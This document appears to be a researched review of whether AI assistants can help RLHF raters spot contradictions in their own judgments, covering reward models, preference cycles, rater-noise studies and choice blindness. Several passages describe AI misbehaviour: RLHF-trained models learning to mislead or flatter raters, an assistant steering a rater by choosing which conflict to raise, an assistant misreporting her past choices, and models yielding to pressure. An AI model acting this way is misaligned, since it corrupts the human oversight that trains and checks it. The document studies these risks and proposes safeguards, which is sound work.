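# Can AI Assistants Help Overseers Find Inconsistencies in Their Own Judgments?

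## What overseers judge and what counts as an inconsistency

An *overseer* is anyone whose judgment developers use to train, evaluate or supervise an AI system. Some overseers compare two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Others review code, check a summary against its source document, or decide whether an output breaks a written policy. An overseer who scores or compares outputs is a *rater*.

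Like everyone, overseers contradict themselves. A rater may approve an answer on Monday and reject the same answer on Thursday, or praise brevity in her notes and then choose the longer response. An AI *assistant*, meaning a system that helps an overseer judge, can go through hundreds of her judgments and pick out the ones that conflict, which a tired person rarely does. She may then correct a real mistake, or she may just come to agree with the assistant. These outcomes are hard to tell apart, and it helps to know first what happens to a judgment after someone makes it.

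### From comparisons to a reward model

Many of these judgments go into *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training a model toward outputs that raters would probably prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to aim for. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which clip a person would pick. The robot then learned to behave in ways the reward model predicted people would prefer. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human time.

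For a chatbot, overseers judge written answers instead of clips. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, gives

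$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the judge picks each option half the time. If one option leads by one point, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

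The scores reflect whatever influenced the raters' choices. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference data are not ground truth, because people produce them under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not, and training can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the case where the reward model favours answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the model's original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with the mistake 10% of the time before training,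 and agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones. With the same bias in the raters, the trained model agrees 23% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 69% of the time if $\beta = 3$.

Such tilts matter more as outputs become harder to check, because a rater who cannot verify an answer has to go by how it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% after it. The size of that effect is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found that the reward model had never been given the stories, and that the software had cut them so short that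 some 86–88% of examples did not contain the answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Overseers will still have to use their own judgment, even with better checking tools. Many proposals for supervising advanced systems break a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of these questions, such as how much weight an experiment deserves, will remain judgment calls on which experts disagree. In those cases, supervision depends on one person's judgments, so it matters whether they are consistent with each other.

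### Kinds of inconsistency

Here, an *inconsistency* is a conflict among one person's judgments, or between her judgments and rules she has stated, that prevents her from keeping them all. *Coherence* is the absence of inconsistency. The definition is limited to one person because two raters who disagree with each other have not contradicted themselves, and pooling people's choices can produce a contradiction even when each person's choices are consistent.

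The simplest inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question at different times. For example, a rater marks an explanation of compound interest as clear on Monday, forgets it, and marks the same text as confusing on Thursday. Fatigue or a run of bad answers just beforehand might cause this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that if working conditions systematically shift the rater's state, the reward model may learn the effects of that shift along with her opinion of the answers.

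People's answers can also change with the wording of a question. A rater might judge one reply more helpful but say she would rather have received the other. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between short stretches of driving in a simple game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. In one experiment, changing only the question significantly shifted people's choices in some settings. Both sets of choices can be sensible, since one drive may collect more points while the other shows better decisions. Different answers are therefore inconsistent only if the person thinks both questions mean the same thing.

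Preferences can also be circular, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A score can contradict the reasons written beside it, as when a rater notes that an answer "gets the central legal point wrong" but gives it five out of five for accuracy. A verdict can break a rule that the person accepts, as when she agrees that no answer may state a drug dose without advising the reader to check it, then passes an answer that gives a dose without that advice.

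Some of these inconsistencies take more interpretation to spot than others. A computer can find a repeated question or a circle mechanically. Deciding that a written reason implies a low score takes judgment, and the assistant may get it wrong. In the drug example, the rule may also be at fault, since perhaps it should exempt emergencies. *Reconciliation* is the step in which a person who has seen an inconsistency revises a judgment or a rule, or leaves both unchanged.

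### A cycle and its three repairs

A circle of preferences need not come from carelessness. Take three answers to a question about refinancing a mortgage:

- On accuracy, A is best, then B, then C.
- On brevity, B is best, then C, then A.
- On clarity, C is best, then A, then B.

A rater compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks from each pair the one that is better on more of these qualities. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and clarity, her choices form a cycle, even though her rule is reasonable and she has applied it correctly. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same general explanation of cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons. A dataset with only two answers per question cannot contain a cycle, however confused its raters were.

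No Bradley–Terry scores reproduce these preferences. The model makes A the more likely choice over B only if $r_A > r_B$, and B the more likely choice over C only if $r_B > r_C$. Together these imply $r_A > r_C$, but the third preference, C over A, requires $r_C > r_A$. If the scores give A a 75% chance against B, and B a 75% chance against C, the odds are three to one in each comparison. Multiplying them gives A odds of nine to one against C, so the model assigns the rater's third choice a probability of only 10%. With one vote for each preference, the best fit scores all three answers equally and predicts a 50% chance for either answer in every comparison.

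Some researchers represent the cycle instead of trying to remove it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each answer with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Its model reproduced cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary score with a separate cyclic part and reports modest gains on a standard test of reward models. Both approaches are sound ways to describe what raters chose, but neither helps a rater decide which of the three answers is best.

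She can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the comparisons. Each answer has lost exactly once, so if she reverses that loss, the answer beats both of the others.

| Preference the rater reverses | Resulting order | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |
| C over A | A, B, C | A |

Every repair in the table changes one judgment, so looking for the smallest change doesn't settle which repair to make. Ties like this are common. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts how many consistent orderings are tied for closest to each possible pattern of preferences over a few options, including patterns with gaps. The average is 2.6 for three options and 9.4 for five, and with five options fewer than one pattern in ten has a single closest ordering.

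Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study a person who ranks item 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, then must accept that 3 is better than 1. In their account, the person decides which comparisons to give up by ranking the comparisons themselves. Someone who holds more firmly to 1 over 2 ends with the order 3, 1, 2, and someone who holds more firmly to 2 over 3 ends with 2, 3, 1. Haret and Wallner do not try to say which order is right. Item 1 comes first in neither, because the new comparison was treated as beyond question.

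An assistant makes a decision of this sort whenever it chooses what to ask about. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The assistant truthfully tells her that her preference for A over B conflicts with the other two, and that she may want to look at A and B again. If she reverses that comparison, B wins. If the assistant had asked an equally truthful question about B and C and she had reversed that comparison, C would have won. If people reverse a comparison 40% of the time when someone questions it, the assistant gets the winner of its choice 40% of the time without offering an opinion on any answer. Committee chairs have a similar power when majority preferences form a cycle, because the order of the votes can determine what passes.

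A developer might naturally build an assistant to query the judgments it disagrees with, and so produce the same effect without intending to. This would still be *steering*, which means moving a person's judgments toward the assistant's view by something other than the merits of the reasons given. Showing the rater all the comparisons at once and asking which she trusts least would leave more of the choice with her.

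### Help with the object and help with the judge

If the assistant questioned the rater's preference for answer A over answer B because A gets the interest rate wrong, it would be giving help with the object. This kind of help points out a flaw in the answer, which the rater can check against the world. Help with the judge instead points out a conflict among her own judgments, which she can check against her own record. For example, the assistant might remark that she marked down one answer for lacking sources and praised another that also had none.

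The two kinds of help require different things from the assistant. To find the wrong interest rate, it has to know something about mortgages, possibly more than the rater does, and she may be unable to tell a real flaw from an imaginary one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics can invent problems. Pointing out a cycle takes no knowledge of the subject, so help with the judge is attractive where the rater cannot check the answers. However, a cycle alone does not show which judgment to give up.

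Removing an inconsistency doesn't guarantee that a rater's judgments become more accurate. Suppose the correct order from best to worst is A, B, C, and she correctly prefers A to B and B to C but wrongly prefers C to A. If she reverses the wrong judgment, all three are right. If she reverses either of the others, her judgments become consistent, but two are wrong instead of one. If she finds the mistaken comparison with probability $q$, she will have $2(1-q)$ errors on average after the repair. This is less than one error only if $q$ is greater than $1/2$, and choosing at random gives $q = 1/3$.

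People can also be consistently wrong from the start. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will never produce a cycle, and she will choose the same way next month. The bias toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues analyse can be just as consistent, and a reward model would fit it easily. If judgments of fact are inconsistent, at least one of them is mistaken, but they can all be mistaken even when they are consistent.

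The assistant's judgments can contain cycles too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found, across 20 language models, that more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices on material from the question site Quora (a correlation of −0.67). But when *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers, cycles still occurred, at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that such cycles can come from several competing orderings inside one model, as with the rater's three qualities. An assistant's opinions may well be more consistent than the rater's, but that is not a reason for her to adopt them.

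### Three yardsticks

When the truth is known, accuracy is the obvious measure. Wen and colleagues, for instance, compared hurried judgments with answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit. They also reported the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve. This rate matters separately because approving a wrong answer in RLHF trains the model to produce more like it.

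Many judgments can't be checked against a right answer. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is none, as when judging which of two poems is better. An evaluator can instead ask whether the person still endorses the revision later, preferably after some days and without the assistant present. Philosophers have a related ideal, *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person's judgments and principles support one another after mutual revision. Later endorsement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a person whom the assistant talked into a mistake may still believe it. But asking later does catch revisions that people make only to be agreeable or to finish the task.

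The remaining measure is how far people move toward the assistant's view when the assistant is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following the assistant when it is wrong and one's unaided judgment would have been right. A gain in accuracy can hide this. If a rater who is right 70% of the time alone copies every answer from an assistant that is right 85% of the time, her accuracy rises by 15 points, but she now misses every error the assistant makes, including those she would have caught by herself. If the assistant is also the system under supervision, those are the errors she was supposed to find. Experimenters can detect over-reliance only on items where they know the assistant is wrong, so they need an answer key for those items or have to plant the errors themselves.

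## Raters who contradict themselves and do not notice

Saying that an assistant changed a rater's judgment assumes that she already had one. Survey researchers have doubted this about their respondents since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters also give answers without having an opinion, because their job requires them to score whatever appears on the screen.

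### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, which they illustrate with 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each case, one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases |
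|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or not reading | A reply that only repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

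Each weakness in raters' judgments has its own proposed test. Showing the same item again after a delay should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers catches raters who choose the first acceptable one. Comparing a rater's scores on several items that involve the same value shows whether she has a steady position on that value.

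The tests separate the types less cleanly than this suggests. All 44 cases failed the same repeated-item test. The researchers then assigned the types by reading the content and asking whether anyone could hold a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but that follows largely from the criterion. An assistant that tried to explain such conflicts would have to make the same debatable judgment.

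It is also hard to say how common the problem is. The researchers found that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem, because two different replies to the same prompt may deserve different scores. Of the 136 conflicts they found in PRISM, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 also involved identical replies. The 44 strict cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers studied only the conflicts.

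PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, offers firmer evidence. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

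On a pair of prompts about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. The average scores were still almost equal (48 and 49) because some raters scored the first prompt higher and others the second. On the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. Raters tended to shift in the same direction, so adding more of them would not have removed the difference. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a careful rater might disagree. For example, one of the reverse-engineering prompts rules out exploiting the weaknesses it asks about, while the other asks for detailed steps.

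### Removing the inconsistent raters

A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, with a measure that needs no repeated items. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater treats the prompts in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the rater's scores. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

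The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. This is the gap between the two groups, though the paper's abstract presents it as the amount by which filtering moves the average. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

The researchers also simulated a small project in which five raters score each prompt, and a prompt counts as "harmful" if most of its scores are above 50. They report that filtering flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 flipped labels when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 is 18.6% of about 91. If so, dropping the less consistent raters changed about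 11% of labels. The researchers do not report how many labels would have flipped if a random half of the raters had voted, which would show how much of the change is due to chance.

Even if the full 18.6% is right, the new labels need not be better. A rater who gives 15 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one raises her ratio by telling them apart, whereas someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions privacy looks very consistent. The consistent raters were also stricter, so filtering makes the policy stricter without anyone having chosen that policy on its merits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found no sign that developers could screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, because age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

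Consistency tests also cannot detect a rater who misunderstands the question in the same way every time. Suppose a developer wants "helpful" to include emotional support, but a rater takes it to mean "informative". She will score a grieving user's conversation the same way on Monday and Thursday, and under any wording that keeps the word "helpful". Detecting the misunderstanding requires interviews, or a statistical comparison of how different groups of raters treat the same item.

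Basic consistency checks are cheap. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of items in a job of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They advise placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't just remember their first answer. They also advise 15 to 20 repeats per person to get a usable estimate of that person's consistency. Bringing raters back after a week or two for a fuller study can double the cost.

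### When the two questions differ

Some judgments appear to contradict each other because they respond to different questions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 workers score single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 choose between pairs of the same answers. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the choices in 58% of comparisons. Different people did the two tasks, so these disagreements were not cases of workers contradicting themselves. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, and its scores and choices disagreed at almost the same rate, 59.4%. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since the workers gave many answers the top score of 7.

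The people who scored single answers favoured dense ones, while those who compared pairs cared more about accuracy. The choice of method also affected which system looked better. When people compared answers directly, tuning a system on comparisons increased its lead over the reference model by 11.2 percentage points, while tuning it on scores increased the lead by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. An assistant that compares a rater's scores with her choices will therefore find many conflicts that she could reasonably decline to fix.

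### Noise or a change of mind

Repeating exactly the same question avoids this problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers ran two experiments of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed answers from 19 people in one and 52 in the other. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs recurred, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people would not recognise the pairs.

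People repeated their own answer about 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. On the three contested cases in the larger experiment, they gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. They had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Asking "are you sure?" evidently does little to reveal contradictions, because each choice seems right when the person makes it.

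Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each person's choices and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). Haste does not explain the changes in people's answers, because on contested cases they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case).

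The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even for someone whose views never change. If a patient's lead over another gives him an 87% chance of being chosen, two separate answers about the same pair will conflict with probability $2 \times 0.87 \times 0.13$, or about 23%. A person may also be indifferent between two patients. Choosing a different one each time is then not a mistake, though the choice still matters a great deal to the patients.

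In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish such noise from a real change of mind. They analysed the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session included the same six cases twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case.

That percentage alone cannot show whether someone changed her mind. Imagine two people who each see one case ten times:

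| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| Second person | A, B | B, A | A, B | A, A | B, A |

Both people choose A six times out of ten, so both are 60% stable. The first switches once, between sessions, as someone who had reconsidered might, while the second contradicts herself within four of the five sessions.

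Keswani and colleagues looked for this difference in people's answers as a whole. For each person and session they fitted a model of how much weight she gave to each feature, then checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for agreement by chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

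If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, stability is 0.70. Someone who has settled views but answers noisily should have unstable answers to the repeated cases but a stable model. Fifty-five people fit this pattern. Another 49 had stable answers but an unstable model, 147 were stable on both measures, and 153 were stable on neither. The researchers split both measures at the median, so these counts do not show how common each type is.

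People whose repeated answers were stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got tired. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures showed the largest shifts in weights. But Keswani and colleagues added up the shifts from session to session, and that total can only grow, even if the weights vary at random. They accept that one can rarely tell from choices alone why an individual changed.

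In the earlier study, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 89% of cases, because 60 choices are not many to learn from. Models fitted to a real person's separate sessions agreed on 80%, and models fitted to two different people agreed on 73%. So more than half of the apparent drift between one person's sessions would have occurred even if she had been perfectly consistent.

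A tool that flagged every changed answer as an error would often be wrong. Suppose a rater scores heavy drinkers lower at first, then decides after a hundred cases that past drinking should not count. A tool that restored her most frequent answer would bring back the view she had given up. If she was instead indifferent between the options, the same correction would treat her arbitrary choices as a firm preference. A better tool would show her the conflicting choices with their dates and ask whether she meant to change her answer.

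Her explanation would help, but it might not be accurate. People who finished all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched actual choices least well among the people with the most stable answers, who said they used more features than they did. The difference between groups was borderline, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. A later section discusses the separate problem of recovering the criteria people actually apply.

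### Choices that people did not make

To notice a contradiction, a rater also has to remember her earlier choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*.

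Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of work RLHF raters do. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Less than a second after some choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not notice 91% of these 200 swaps.

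One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer for its "specific and accurate information".

Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the content of the swapped answer. Another 69 matched the answer the person had really chosen, as if they were explaining their choice from memory without looking closely at the page, and 71 were too vague to match either answer. People objected in the remaining 18 cases, and all of these objections came from 11 people. Nine others said nothing at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people who seem not to notice may simply see no reason to complain.

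Fifty people is a small sample. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86–94% for the share of swaps that went unnoticed, but it is probably too narrow because it treats four swaps on one person like swaps on four people. The participants may also not have cared much about their choices, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely more than chance. Professional raters might notice more swaps, especially on platforms that keep both answers in view.

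Replacing the raters with models does not reliably solve the problem. Wu had fifteen language models, released in 2024 and 2025, choose between answers and give reasons, then calmly but falsely told them they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. All of them could have checked, because their first reply was still in the conversation. When that reply gave the choice without reasons, four models did significantly worse, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected almost all of the false reports.

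Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time. Because the model had been told its choice correctly, this was compliance, and a better record of its choices would not prevent it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

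Wu then tested what happens when wrong labels reach training, by reversing some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons. If people prefer one answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of the labels is flipped at random, the data will show a preference of

$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

With $p = 90\%$ and $s = 30\%$, this gives 66%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but the same answer stays ahead. The usual accuracy test checks only which answer scores higher, so it can miss most of the damage. In Wu's smaller reward model, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, although flipping 16% was enough to halve the average gap. In the larger model, halving the gap took flipping 33% of the labels.

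As the real preference signal weakened, the smaller model relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information, so the picks were inevitably no better than random. But the model trained on these labels gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

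The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% for random flips. The kidney studies suggest that people are least stable on close calls like these. Wu's test is still a worst case, because it reversed all of these comparisons, while an undecided rater would reverse about half.

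None of these rates comes from the experiment with people. A rating platform normally stores the rater's click, which doesn't change if the rater fails to notice a swapped page. But software can corrupt labels on its own. Wu cites a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. People found it only by manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

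### Keeping a record the assistant cannot change

An assistant that points out a conflict between a rater's judgments has to tell her what those judgments were. If it misreports one, she may believe the false report. This is an extrapolation, because Wu tested a web page, not an assistant. But an assistant's summary of last week's work would be harder to check than a page that appears a second after the choice.

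A single false report can create an inconsistency where there was none. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so A wins. The assistant tells her that she chose C over A. Her preferences now seem to form a cycle, and if she reverses either of the other two choices, A no longer wins. She can get back to A only by disputing the report or by reversing a choice she never made. The effect may last. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices between faces followed the swapped ones, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

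The remedy is a log that the assistant can read but not edit. Each entry should record the exact question, both answers as they appeared on the screen, the rater's choice, the time and any reason she gave. When the assistant reports a conflict, the software should display the original entries in full beside the claim, so that she does not have to rely on the assistant's paraphrase. If she changes her mind, the software should add a new entry and keep the old one. The dates would then help distinguish a lasting change from noise, and an auditor could check whether the assistant had quoted her correctly.

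Asking her for a short reason with each choice would probably also help, because she could later compare that reason with the answer the assistant says she chose. Some of the models in Wu's experiment caught far more false reports when their reasons were on record, but Wu did not test this with people. Even a perfect log shows only what she clicked, not whether she had an opinion at the time.

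## People shown that their choices break rules they endorsed

A tool might use an accurate log to show a rater that two of her choices break a rule she accepts. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how people respond in this situation, through experiments that use gambles and no AI. Gambles are useful here because theories of rational choice include simple rules for them, called *axioms*, that people often break. An observer can't tell from the choice alone whether the person made a mistake or never accepted the rule.

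In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge whether their own choices were mistakes. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first picked the rules they wanted to follow, then chose between gambles, and finally saw where their choices conflicted with those rules.

### Picking the rules

Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles paying between $0 and $30. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. If that decision was randomly selected for payment, participants who had accepted the rule received the gamble it chose, so they had reason to accept only rules that would lead to gambles they liked.

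Six of the rules were standard axioms:

- *Transitivity*: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose A from A, B and C, you still choose A when C is not on offer.
- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, you choose it every time.
- *First-order stochastic dominance*: if A gives you at least as good a chance as B of winning any given amount or more, you choose A.
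- *Independence*: if you choose A over B, you make the same choice when a coin toss may replace your pick with some third gamble C.
- *Branch independence*: if both options include the same chance of getting C, replacing C with D in both does not change your choice.

Each axiom also had an opposite, which served as a control. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A, which produces a cycle like the one among the three mortgage answers. Few people should want to follow such a rule, but a participant who accepted rules to please the researchers, or to avoid the effort of choosing, would also accept the opposites. Participants also saw six meaningless rules, which made it harder to notice that each axiom was paired with an opposite.

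Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to show that people break the axioms. Participants were no more likely to obey the axioms they had accepted than the ones they had declined. They broke accepted axioms 30% of the time and declined ones 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

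### One conflict in numbers

Nielsen and Rehbeck illustrate the last stage with three gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| Grey | 40% | $6 | $2.40 |
| White | 20% | $7 | $1.40 |

A participant picks the black lottery when offered black, grey and white, but picks grey when offered only black and grey. White is worse than black because it gives the same chance of a smaller prize, and its presence may have made black look good. If she has accepted independence of irrelevant alternatives, she then sees that rule and both choices on one screen, with a short, neutrally worded note explaining that the rule would have led to a different choice.

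The participant could change either choice, drop the rule, do some of each or change nothing. Her revised decisions could also affect her payment. The screen did not favour the rule over the choices, although changing nothing took the least effort.

As with a cycle of preferences, the option she ends up with depends on which choice she changes. If she changes her first choice, she takes grey both times, and if she changes her second, she takes black both times. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted either change as a sign that the original choice was a mistake, and they did not analyse which gambles people moved towards.

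The table shows the outcomes for each axiom. The last column gives the share of conflicts in which people who had accepted an axiom's opposite, then made choices that violated that opposite, changed their choices to fit it.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
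| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

In the few remaining cases, people made changes that left a conflict, or changed their choices and also dropped the rule. The overall 47% depends heavily on the mix of questions, because 194 of the 468 conflicts came from dominance. If each axiom counted equally, the average would be 57%.

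Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised decisions are closer to what people want, since people made them with more information. That is reasonable, but nobody asked the participants again a week later. Some may also have tired of the task. Participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time. The difference was not statistically significant, but in another version of the experiment, with more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

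### How much of the correction survives

A person who changes a choice to fit a rule may have recognised a mistake, or may just be going along with whatever rule is on the screen. Comparing each axiom with its opposite helps to distinguish these explanations. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. Nielsen and Rehbeck had counted every violation separately, so people who broke many rules had more influence on the result. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each person and rule, the share of violations that the person corrected by changing choices. This share was significantly higher for the axiom than for its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

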